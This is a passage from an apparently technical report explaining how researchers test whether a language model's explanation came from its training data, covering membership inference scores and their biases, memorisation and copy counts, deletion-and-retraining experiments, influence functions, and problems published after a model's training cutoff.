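### From a score to a probability

Researchers evaluate a score by applying it to texts whose membership they know. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members have losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and three non-members have losses of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

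The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would label half of all non-members as members. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful for drawing a conclusion about a single explanation. The tester sets a threshold that only, say, 1 per cent of non-members pass, then measures the share of members that pass.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, list the best published results on several test sets. On one set of scientific papers, the best attack flagged 2.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If π is the probability of membership before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a text is flagged:

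$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Probability of membership before the test | If the test flags the text | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 22% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.98% |

A flag is modest evidence that a text was in the training data. The test misses 97.5 per cent of the texts that were, so a missing flag is almost no evidence that a text was absent. Even when a text was in the training data, the model's explanation may have come from somewhere else.

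### When the model wrote the explanation

A model's loss on an explanation it has just generated will be low whether or not the explanation was in its training data, because the model generated the tokens from the same probabilities used to calculate the loss. If the model always outputs the most likely token, and that token has a probability of 0.7 at each step, the loss is 0.36 nats per token, even if nobody has ever written the explanation before.

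The other single-model scores have the same problem. A model's own answer contains few very unlikely tokens, so it scores high on Min-K%. Replacing a word in the answer will usually raise the loss, because the model gave the original word a high probability, so the neighbour comparison will also point to membership. And if a tester gives the model the first half of its own answer, it may well produce something close to the second half.

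Comparing with a reference model removes part of the problem. If several other models also find the ice explanation easy, its low loss needs no special history. The comparison is still biased, though. Let p_M(x) be the probability that M gives to a whole text. If M picks its tokens at random according to its probabilities, then for any reference model R,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim M}\left[\ln p_M(x) - \ln p_R(x)\right] \ge 0$$

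By Gibbs' inequality, no other model gives a language model M's writing a higher log-probability, on average, than M itself does. A threshold based on human writing would therefore flag too many of M's answers as recited. A fair threshold would have to come from other explanations that M certainly didn't recite, and these are hard to find.

The alternative is to test a suspected source, such as a paragraph from a particular textbook. The model didn't write the paragraph, so its loss won't necessarily be low. But someone first has to find the textbook, perhaps with the embedding search described earlier. And if the paragraph's wording is close to the model's answer, its loss will be low for the same reason the answer's is.

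### Members and non-members that differed in other ways

Early results looked strong. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) traces them to two studies. Shi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B on Wikipedia passages and 0.88 for GPT-3 on books. An earlier team led by Meeus reported 0.86 on books for OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Since nobody outside the companies knew exactly what was in the closed corpora, both teams sorted texts by date. They took members from sources that developers commonly trained on, and non-members from similar texts published after the model's release or training cutoff.

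Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on all of the Pile except a randomly chosen part. That part gave them non-members from the same sources and period as the members. For Wikipedia, they also tried two other sets of non-members, one with articles written after the cutoff and one with passages that shared few 7-grams with the training data. The table gives AUCs for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

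| Attack | Whole Pile | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, little overlap | Wikipedia, later articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Compression | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The attacks did barely better than guessing in a fair comparison, but the same attacks on the same model looked quite good when the non-members were written later than the members. Computer code was the only source in the Pile on which any attack reached an AUC above 0.6.

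Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak signal. One is that a large model is trained on most of its text about once, among billions of other documents. In support of this, the attacks did steadily better on a set of models trained for more passes over the same data, up to 14. The other is that non-members share some text with members. In a typical held-out passage from PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, 41 per cent of the 7-grams also occurred in the training data.

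They also tested how much a member can change before the attacks miss it. They replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in members with words of similar meaning and used a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary non-members. The loss test flagged only 2.5 per cent of the altered scientific papers and 2.3 per cent of the altered Wikipedia passages, so it flagged near-copies of training texts less often than ordinary non-members. Checking for a low loss on a reworded explanation is therefore a poor way to look for its original in the training data, which fits the failure on Arabic translations described in the previous section.

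Meeus and colleagues showed that a classifier trained only on the word counts of each passage could easily separate members from non-members, without using a language model. On Shi's Wikipedia set it reached an AUC of 0.99, mostly because of years such as 2014 and 2023. On Shi's books it reached 0.94, helped by contractions such as "didn't", which were more common in one group than the other. For the older books in their previous study, they had matched members and non-members by original publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard notices it adds to each book. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89.

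On random splits of the Pile, the same classifier scored close to 0.5, as expected. Meeus and colleagues then ran nine attacks on a Pythia model using such a split. None of them, including five that had supposedly improved on older attacks, did significantly better than chance.

Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on each of eight published test sets without using the model under attack. On Shi's Wikipedia set, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best attack had found 43 per cent of members, while word counts found 95 per cent. Members and non-members differed even in the scientific papers used in the Bayes calculation above, which were only a month apart. The members were from February 2023 and the non-members from March, and the March papers were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a short list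 of words typical of February flagged 2.7 per cent of members, slightly more than the 2.5 per cent flagged by the best attack with access to a model. The 71 per cent in the calculation may therefore be too high, because some or all of the attack's small success could come from differences in topic rather than membership.

Hallinan and colleagues' text-only test shows the same pattern on newer models. For GPT-4, it reached an AUC of 0.84 on Wikipedia passages separated by date, but only 0.57 on old and new versions of the same articles. The second comparison may be too hard, because two versions of an article share some of their text. But the test also scored only 0.53 to 0.54 on Pythia and 0.52 to 0.54 on OLMo, where the researchers knew the training data.

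Results were much better on post-training data, which matters because this data often includes worked explanations. For the first set of Tülu models, which Ai2 and others had tuned on a known mix of instructions, coverage gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85 and the loss gave 0.84 to 0.92. However, the non-members came from instruction datasets that Tülu's developers had considered and rejected, so differences between the datasets could account for some of this success. Hallinan and colleagues didn't report how well word counts alone would separate members from non-members.

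### The missing false-positive rate

Better test sets would show how well an attack works on average. They still wouldn't give the chance of a false alarm for one particular text, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. That chance depends on what the model would have been like if it had trained on everything except the text. If D is the training data, the false-positive rate for a text x is

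$$\text{FPR}(x) = P\left(\text{the test flags } x \mid M \text{ trained on } D \text{ without } x\right)$$

Estimating it requires retraining the model without x, preferably many times. Outsiders don't know D or the training procedure, and retraining a large model is too expensive anyway.

The obvious substitute is to count the test's false alarms on other texts that the model certainly didn't train on, but this can badly underestimate how often the test would falsely flag x. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without x have a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, while their loss on every other unseen text is 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will falsely flag x half the time but produce no false alarms on the other texts. Something like this could happen with explanations, because a standard one may be easy for a model to predict even if other unseen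 texts are not.

Later texts are an even worse substitute. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that gave 1 per cent false positives on recent Wikipedia articles, but the same thresholds gave between 7.5 and 10.3 per cent on ordinary non-members, depending on the attack. Suppose a test flags 20 per cent of members, and the probability of membership was 50 per cent beforehand. A flag would raise that probability to 95 per cent if the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, but only to 67 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

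A publisher might instead compare a published passage with an unpublished draft of it. Zhang and colleagues object that other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model can learn its wording without training on the original. This is a serious problem for a publisher who wants to prove in court that a company used its file. It matters less for finding where an explanation came from, since an explanation learned from a quotation is still in the training data.

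There is one design that does give a firm error rate. Before publishing a text, the author adds a detail chosen at random from a set of equally suitable alternatives, such as a nine-digit identifier. The tester later ranks all the alternatives by their loss under the model. If the model never trained on the text or a copy of it, the true detail is as likely to be in one place in the ranking as in any other, so for a set of N alternatives,

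$$P(\text{the true detail ranks in the top } k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

A physics textbook author could put a random three-digit serial number on the bolt in a problem about floating ice, then check whether a model gives that number the lowest loss of all 1,000 possible numbers. A model that had not trained on the page would do so with a probability of at most one in 1,000. The number has to be added before publication, so the method can't help with existing textbooks. A model may also train on the page without learning the number, so a middling rank is only weak evidence that the page was absent from the training data.

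Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof: watermarks that the author adds to the text in advance, and getting the model to reproduce a long stretch of the text.

### More reference models and more texts

The weak results might mean that pretraining leaves little trace, or only that the attacks are crude. A much stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack, trains many reference models, some on data with the text and some on data without it. It then checks which group the target model's loss fits better:

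$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\left(L(x;M) \mid x \text{ in training}\right)}{p\left(L(x;M) \mid x \text{ not in training}\right)}$$

This comes close to the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say is necessary. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested it with 128 reference models, on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on parts of the web corpus C4. It reports that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, so training leaves at least some detectable trace. But the researchers controlled all the training, and nobody is likely to train 128 copies of a commercial model to find the source of one explanation.

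Other recent attacks use the model's internals, so they need access to its weights. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses signals from attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) uses changes that gradients cause in the model's internal features. Like the older attacks, these need to be tested on members and non-members separated at random.

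Combining many texts can also strengthen a faint signal. Meeus and colleagues describe document-level tests, which pool the scores of many passages from a document, and dataset-level tests, such as Maini and colleagues' method of feeding the scores into a single statistical test. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.51, the two averages are only 0.035 standard deviations apart. With 100 independent texts in each group, nobody could distinguish this gap from chance. With 10,000 in each group, the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 100 tries.

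Pooling magnifies any difference in style or date along with the trace of training, so it still needs well-matched non-members. When Meeus and colleagues applied document-level tests to whole scientific papers from a random split of the Pile, the results were barely better than chance. A positive result for a dataset would also apply only to the collection as a whole, so it could suggest that a model trained on a publisher's physics textbooks, but not that it trained on the page about ice.

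### Sentences with known numbers of copies

Most of these studies label each text only as a member or a non-member, though a sentence may occur in a corpus once or ten thousand times. Nik Khah used infini-gram's exact counts to find how many copies are needed before the loss indicates membership.

The ordinary sentences came from the middle of six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby-Dick*. He made most of the non-members by replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonym and checking that the new version didn't occur in the corpus. He also used twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels and sentences from the Gettysburg Address. The median number of copies of these lines in OLMo 2's pretraining data was 1,192. The table gives results for the loss test on the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters.

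| Members | Non-members | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 ordinary sentences | mostly one-word edits | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 12 famous lines | one-word edits | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| 12 famous lines | new sentences in modern prose | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

Among the ordinary sentences, more copies didn't make detection easier. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error, but memorisation should make the AUC rise with the number of copies.

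Some of the non-members may have been mislabelled. Thirteen were unedited sentences from the same novels, and infini-gram found no matches for them. The model gave them higher probabilities than it gave the members, and since the novels were in the corpus, it may have been trained on copies with different punctuation. Leaving out these thirteen raises the AUC only from 0.60 to 0.63.

The increase from 0.83 to 0.94 comes entirely from the change in non-members, because both rows use the same twelve famous lines. The modern sentences differ from the famous lines in period and style, while the edits keep nearly all of the famous lines' words. With only twelve lines, the two intervals overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The largest OLMo 2 model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, separated the famous lines perfectly from both sets of non-members, so its results can't be used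 to compare the two sets.

Nik Khah concludes that the difference in loss between a sentence and its one-word edit mostly measures how well the author's word fits. In over 90 per cent of pairs, the original sentence had a lower loss, typically by about 0.4 per token, which makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. A test based on this gap would therefore appear to work very well, but for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, the gap was no larger for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. Austen wrote "quite a week", and "rather a week" is slightly less natural, whether or not a model was trained on the novel. Rewording a sentence from a well-written textbook and comparing the losses would have the same problem.

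To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran 747 sentences through two models with different training data. For each sentence he computed the difference in loss and the difference in the logarithms of the copy counts:

$$\Delta L = L(x;\text{OLMo 2}) - L(x;\text{Pythia})$$

$$\Delta c = \ln(c_{\text{OLMo-mix}} + 1) - \ln(c_{\text{Pile}} + 1)$$

If training on more copies makes a sentence easier to predict, ΔL should fall as Δc rises. The sentence's length, style and subject are the same for both models, so their effects largely cancel out. One model family may still predict Melville better than the other for unrelated reasons, so he compared each sentence only with others from the same novel.

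For the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between copy count and loss difference was −0.084, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. Randomly shuffling the data produced a correlation that strong only 1.6 per cent of the time. For the larger pair, with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.065, and shuffling produced one that strong 6.7 per cent of the time. Copy counts thus explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in the loss difference. Comparing the averages of whole novels gives a much stronger correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair, but this is based on only six points, and it weakened to −0.49 in the larger pair, where memorisation should have been stronger.

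The same comparison can't separate memory from fame for the twelve famous lines, because all of them were more common in OLMo 2's data than in Pythia's, by a fairly similar factor. There is still some evidence of memory, because the gap between a famous line and its edit rose from 0.55 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were equally famous in each case, so fame alone doesn't easily explain the increase. Nik Khah treats this as the first sign that his conclusion might not hold for larger models.

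His study covers models only up to 13 billion parameters, and he ran the largest ones at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise and could hide a faint trace. He also tested only short sentences of literary English, and all the results for high copy counts depend on those twelve lines.

### Common and rare explanations

These results suggest that loss tests are most likely to flag an explanation when the result is least informative. The standard account of why ice floats probably occurs in the training data thousands of times in some form, and a test on a textbook's version would very likely flag it. But a standard explanation is easy to predict even without training on that particular text, so a low loss doesn't show that the model trained on it. The same problem arises with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, where a low loss could come from training on the novel or from the line's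 fame.

For a rare explanation, such as an unusual derivation on one lecturer's website, a coincidence would be much less likely, but the loss will probably give almost no evidence of membership. Nik Khah found only a faint trace even for sentences with tens or hundreds of copies, and there may be only one copy of the lecturer's page.

People copy Austen's sentences exactly but constantly reword explanations, which could make detecting explanations easier or harder. A corpus might contain 5,000 differently worded versions of an argument, each appearing once. Training on them could lower the loss on another version the model had never seen. A test might then wrongly flag that version as training data, even though the argument itself was in the corpus. None of these studies counted rewordings as copies, so how the loss changes with that kind of repetition is unknown.

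## Testing whether a matching document made a difference

Suppose a search finds a textbook page that explains floating ice just as a model did, and the developer's records confirm that the model trained on that page. The OLMoTrace paper warns that such a match doesn't show that the page caused the model's answer. To show that the page made a difference, someone has to find out what the model would have written without it.

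The direct way to test this is to delete the matching document and train the model again. Because training is expensive, researchers also use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, the effect of deleting a document.

### Deleting passages and retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of deleting passages that their models had memorised. They trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, had it always choose the most likely next token, and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and repeated the test.

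The result depended on how much text the filter removed. An exact filter removed only complete copies of each 50-token passage, or about 0.05 per cent of the corpus, and the new model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. The strictest filter removed every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the new model completed only about 1 per cent. But this filter also removed 31 per cent of the corpus, so some of the drop may have come from training on much less text.

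The retrained model could still complete many of the deleted passages because the corpus contained near-duplicates. One passage had a heading about teaching resources, then a definition of dyslexia as a learning disability "that is neurological in origin". The model correctly continued with the difficulties that characterise it, such as poor spelling. Other pages presumably give the same definition under different headings, so deleting this 50-token passage left the definition in the corpus. Liu and colleagues took a few of the passages the model could still complete, chosen at random, and searched the corpus for text that differed from them by fewer than 20 edits. They found near-duplicates of every one.

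The passages that remained after the strictest filter were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on different text could also complete a larger share of these, which suggests a model can complete them while remembering little of any particular document. Liu and colleagues found no completions that went beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing recognisable patterns.

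The dyslexia example shows that an exact deletion can tell us little about recitation. The model could produce the definition without training on that particular page, but it was almost certainly still reproducing a definition from its training data.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-filter experiment on a larger corpus. They took 1,000 passages that OLMo-2-1B had memorised, then trained a model of the same design on 210 billion tokens that contained no exact copies of them. The new model completed 74.4 per cent of the passages, though an appendix gives the figure only as "above 60%". Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. One was an advertisement for family-history records, aimed at finding more relatives named Karri. If the company used the same advertisement for other surnames, deleting the Karri version would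 have made little difference.

Deleting the copies explains at most part of the other quarter, because some of the loss is ordinary variation between saved versions of the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk picked the passages using one saved version of the original model, and other versions from the same training run completed fewer of them, even though nobody had deleted anything.

### Teaching a text without including it

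Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they tried to teach a model a text using training data that shared no n-gram of a chosen length with that text. They chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a news article, that the models were very unlikely to have seen. They made 2,000 altered versions of each text and trained Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters further on these versions.

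One method creates versions of a text by replacing tokens with random ones, in different places in each version. "Ice floats because hydrogen" might become "Ice lamp because river" in one version and "tennis floats blue hydrogen" in another. Neither version keeps any two neighbouring words from the original, but together they contain the whole phrase. Even the smallest model could reproduce its target text exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random.

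Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case also worked well. A person can still read "iCe fLoATs", but the model receives different tokens, so a search for the original tokens finds nothing. Cutting the text into overlapping pieces and surrounding each with random tokens was much less effective. With pieces of 25 tokens, most models failed to put the text back together. Larger models generally did better with the same training data.

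Web pages contain excerpts, misspelled transcripts and quotations with words missing. A model could piece together an explanation from many such fragments, even if none of them counts as a copy of it. Deleting exact copies from the training data to see whether the model can still give the explanation would then miss the fragments it used.

### Planting texts in the training data

Deletion experiments start with passages a model has already memorised, and these tend to be unusually predictable or common. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing texts at random and inserting them into the training data.

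In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) used this approach to measure how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They further trained four small models on text that included artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of each. They used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorised the original wording. The table shows how many exact copies one altered copy was worth. The first two rows give the range across models, and the others are for GPT-Neo 1.3B alone.

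| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens between runs of 20 | 0.70 |
| Runs of 20 scattered through the training data | 0.48 |
| One random token between all the tokens | 0.21 |

Near-copies are also common. In SlimPajama, an open corpus with duplicate documents already removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 3,000 more copies that differed by up to ten edits. If each near-copy had 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, together they would have the effect of 1,800 exact copies. This rough calculation helps to explain why deleting exact copies often fails to stop a model from completing a passage.

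Shilov and colleagues also found that replacing tokens with words that fit the context led to only slightly more memorisation than replacing them with random words. Paraphrases helped memorisation mainly to the extent that they repeated the original tokens. But this experiment measured memory for wording, so it doesn't show that models learn nothing from rewordings.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of memory in *Hubble*. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data of some models, with each text randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the texts with many copies were not inherently easier to predict, on average, than the texts with none, so any difference in how well the model predicts them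 comes from the copies.

Other models were trained on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. These models could still supply details about the people when asked in new ways. When the question gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many rewordings did better than the one trained on as many exact copies. Rewordings may therefore teach a model the content of a sentence very well while doing little to make it memorize the exact wording.

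The results for test questions gave this idea less support. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, the test of general and specialist knowledge, still failed the originals. On three other tests, a single exact copy of a question raised accuracy, but the gain was mostly limited to the inserted questions. The extra training on duplicate murder mysteries described earlier, by contrast, improved performance on other mysteries too. On WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank test, a model that had seen a question in multiple-choice form did worse on its original form than on questions it had never seen.

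The point in training at which a model sees a text also matters. In some runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one part of training. If the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the tests found no sign that the model still remembered them at the end. Models that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than models that saw them throughout. A matching document from early in training is therefore weaker evidence that the model used it than a match from near the end.

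The same number of copies also left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found that membership tests worked better as copies increased, while Nik Khah found no such improvement for ordinary sentences from novels. In a corpus the size of OLMo 2's, a sentence would need about 2,350 copies to be as frequent as one with 256 copies in 500 billion tokens, and Nik Khah's ordinary sentences had fewer than 1,000.

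A planted text can also make a difference without the model reciting it. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09 per cent of the training data with invented arithmetic puzzles and their worked solutions. The model became much better at solving such puzzles, and slightly better at ones that required more steps than any it had trained on. The planted solutions were all too short for the model to have copied a whole solution to one of these longer puzzles, so it had learned a method from them that it could extend.

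### Estimating influence without retraining

Testing every document by deletion would require a separate training run for each one, and OLMo 2's training data has 3.2 billion documents. An influence function uses calculus to predict what each run would show. It starts from the trained model and asks how its weights would shift if one document counted slightly less, then how that shift would change the loss on the explanation. For a document z in a corpus of N documents, the estimated effect of deleting it is

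$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

f is the loss on the explanation, θ̂ is the trained weights, and θ̂₋z is the weights after training without the document z. The gradient g measures how the loss on the document changes as each weight increases, and q is the same gradient for the loss on the explanation. If the two gradients point in similar directions, changing the weights to fit the document also makes the explanation more likely. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the estimated effect in directions where a small shift in the weights would greatly worsen the model's fit to the other documents. A positive result means deleting the document would make the explanation less likely.

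The simplest case is a model with a single weight θ, whose loss on a number a is (θ − a)²/2. Training sets the weight to the average of the numbers in its documents, and H is 1. If nine documents contain the number 2 and one contains 12, the weight is 3. To estimate how much the document with 12 helps the model predict the number 5, we compute the gradients q = 3 − 5 = −2 and g = 3 − 12 = −9, which give (−2)(−9)/10 = 1.8. If we delete the document and retrain, the weight falls to 2 and the loss on 5 rises from 2 to 4.5, an increase of 2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small.

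A common explanation is harder to trace because a model can depend entirely on a group of documents even if no single one seems to matter. In the model above, if the number to predict is 2, deleting one of the nine documents that contain it raises the loss by only 0.12, because the other eight remain. Deleting all nine raises it by 49.5. The formula estimates an effect of 0.1 for each document, so the nine estimates add up to only 0.9.

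H is far too large to calculate for a real model. For one with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this. Gradient similarity ignores H and checks whether the two gradients, in compressed form, point the same way. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients of the training documents and the queries vary. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with the product of two much smaller tables. A refinement, EK-FAC, adjusts the scale of that approximation.

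The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where any small change to the model's weights would raise the loss. Developers usually stop training large models before that point. The usual corrections make the formula usable, but the result is then closer to how the finished model would respond to a small change in how much a document counts in the loss than to what would happen if someone trained a new model without that document.

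### Influential documents for facts and for arithmetic

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A typical factual question asked for the name and height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or solving an equation for x, depending on the model. For every answer, including its written steps, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated influence on it. Each document had 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

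They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The reasoning figure is generous because it also counts cases where different documents contained different steps. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 would count. In every reasoning answer the researchers found, the steps were split across documents in this way.

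The sample sometimes contained answers to the reasoning questions, but they apparently made little difference. In a random part of the sample, the team found documents outside the 500 most influential that contained individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions and a full answer for one. The influential documents tended to show the procedure with other numbers. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates a slope and a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents that explained the procedure in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

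A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others. Most of the factual questions depended on different documents, as would be expected if the models were looking up each answer separately. The correlation between slope questions could have come from their wording, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although some of the original correlation did seem to come from how the steps were formatted.

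Each document also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models generalised from examples of a procedure instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the reasoning may have depended on rare documents missing from their sample, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

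The models date from 2024, and the questions are much easier than those current systems can handle. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, even though the models had already been fine-tuned when they wrote their answers. This omission matters more for newer models such as Olmo 3, which could have learned an explanation from the worked reasoning in their post-training data.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

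An influence score is a prediction, so researchers can check it by deleting the documents with the highest scores and retraining. Ruis and colleagues did this with the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting influential documents reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. They didn't repeat the test on pretraining data, which would take far more compute.

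Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining data in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, but with models of only 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They studied 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in a sentence that begins "Most adults who left Victoria noticed". For each one, they set aside the training sentences that used the construction. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the model.

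Deleting the influential sentences for a grammar point lowered accuracy on it by a median of about 12 percentage points more than deleting random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary. This extra drop occurred for all 15 grammar points in all five models and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points. Deleting the influential sentences for one grammar point lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the scores can identify text that affects accuracy, at least for groups of thousands of sentences in a small model.

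Most of the influential sentences did not contain the grammar being tested. For 14 of the 15 grammar points, direct examples made up less than 19 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, even before the researchers set any sentences aside. By analogy, the documents that most influence a model's explanation of floating ice might not mention ice.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods rank the right training sentences highly. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. If only the first model learned it, that model must have depended on those sentences, and a good influence method should rank them highly. The models used GPT-2's design and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the highly ranked sentences were relevant,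 but they did not always contain the fact or construction itself. How often they did varied with the method, the size of the model and what the team was looking for.

In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues review, plain BM25 word search beat TrackStar at finding documents that stated a fact. Dai and colleagues found almost the opposite when they deleted sentences and retrained their models. Deleting sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage than deleting those chosen by influence. The two results are compatible because a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Word search is therefore better for checking whether an explanation was available, while influence estimates are more useful for finding out what the model used.

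Neither 2026 study shows that the estimates are reliable for large models. The larger Command R model has about 500 times as many parameters as the ones Dai and colleagues retrained, and the scores could become less accurate as models and corpora grow. A ranking for a single explanation is also less reliable than an average over hundreds of grammar questions. For one reasoning question, Ruis and colleagues found that the top-ranked document was unrelated to the prompt.

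### One document or thousands

Two models could give the same explanation of why solid gallium floats but depend on their training data differently. One might lose the ability to explain it if we deleted a single lecturer's web page, which would resemble recitation. The other might be unaffected by the loss of any one page because it had learned about floating from thousands of problems involving wood, oil and icebergs. That would look more like construction, similar to the slope calculations that Ruis and colleagues studied.

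Thousands of pages explain why ice floats using the same reasons in the same order, so a model could recite that explanation without depending on any particular page. Deleting one page would change almost nothing, just as deleting one of the nine documents containing 2 barely affected the one-weight model. A useful test would have to delete the explanation in all its wordings and languages, but keep the texts that apply the same principles to other things. Finding all the rewordings would require the kind of semantic search described earlier, which misses some rewordings and wrongly flags other texts.

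Deleting a document can also remove facts that the model needs to construct an explanation. If the lecturer's page were the only one that gave the density of solid gallium, deleting it would stop a model from explaining why gallium floats, even if the model had worked out the reasons itself. To test whether the model needed only the page's facts or also its argument, researchers could replace the page with a table containing the same facts but no argument. If the retrained model still gave the explanation, it had needed only the facts. If it failed with the table but succeeded with the original page, it had probably learned the argument from the page too.

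None of these studies ran such a test on an explanation. Researchers would need to train at least three versions of the model, one with the page, one with the table and one with neither. They would probably have to train each version several times, because chance differences in training can also change what a model learns.

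## Problems published after the training cutoff

A text written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. If a mathematics competition takes place in March and the model's training cutoff was the previous December, researchers don't need to search the corpus for the competition's problems or solutions. New problems can therefore serve as a holdout, meaning test material kept out of training, even for models whose training data is not public.

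The test is clean only if these conditions hold:

- The cutoff covers every stage of training, including the later tuning.
- The model can't search the web during the test.
- The problem has no older twin, meaning an earlier problem that is essentially the same.
- The old and new problems are equally difficult, if the test compares scores on the two.
- The graders mark the explanation as well as the final answer.

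Web search is the easiest of these to deal with, because testers can switch it off. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, does so when it tests models on questions drawn from recent research papers. Those papers are online and contain the answers, so a model with web search could look them up.

### When training really ended

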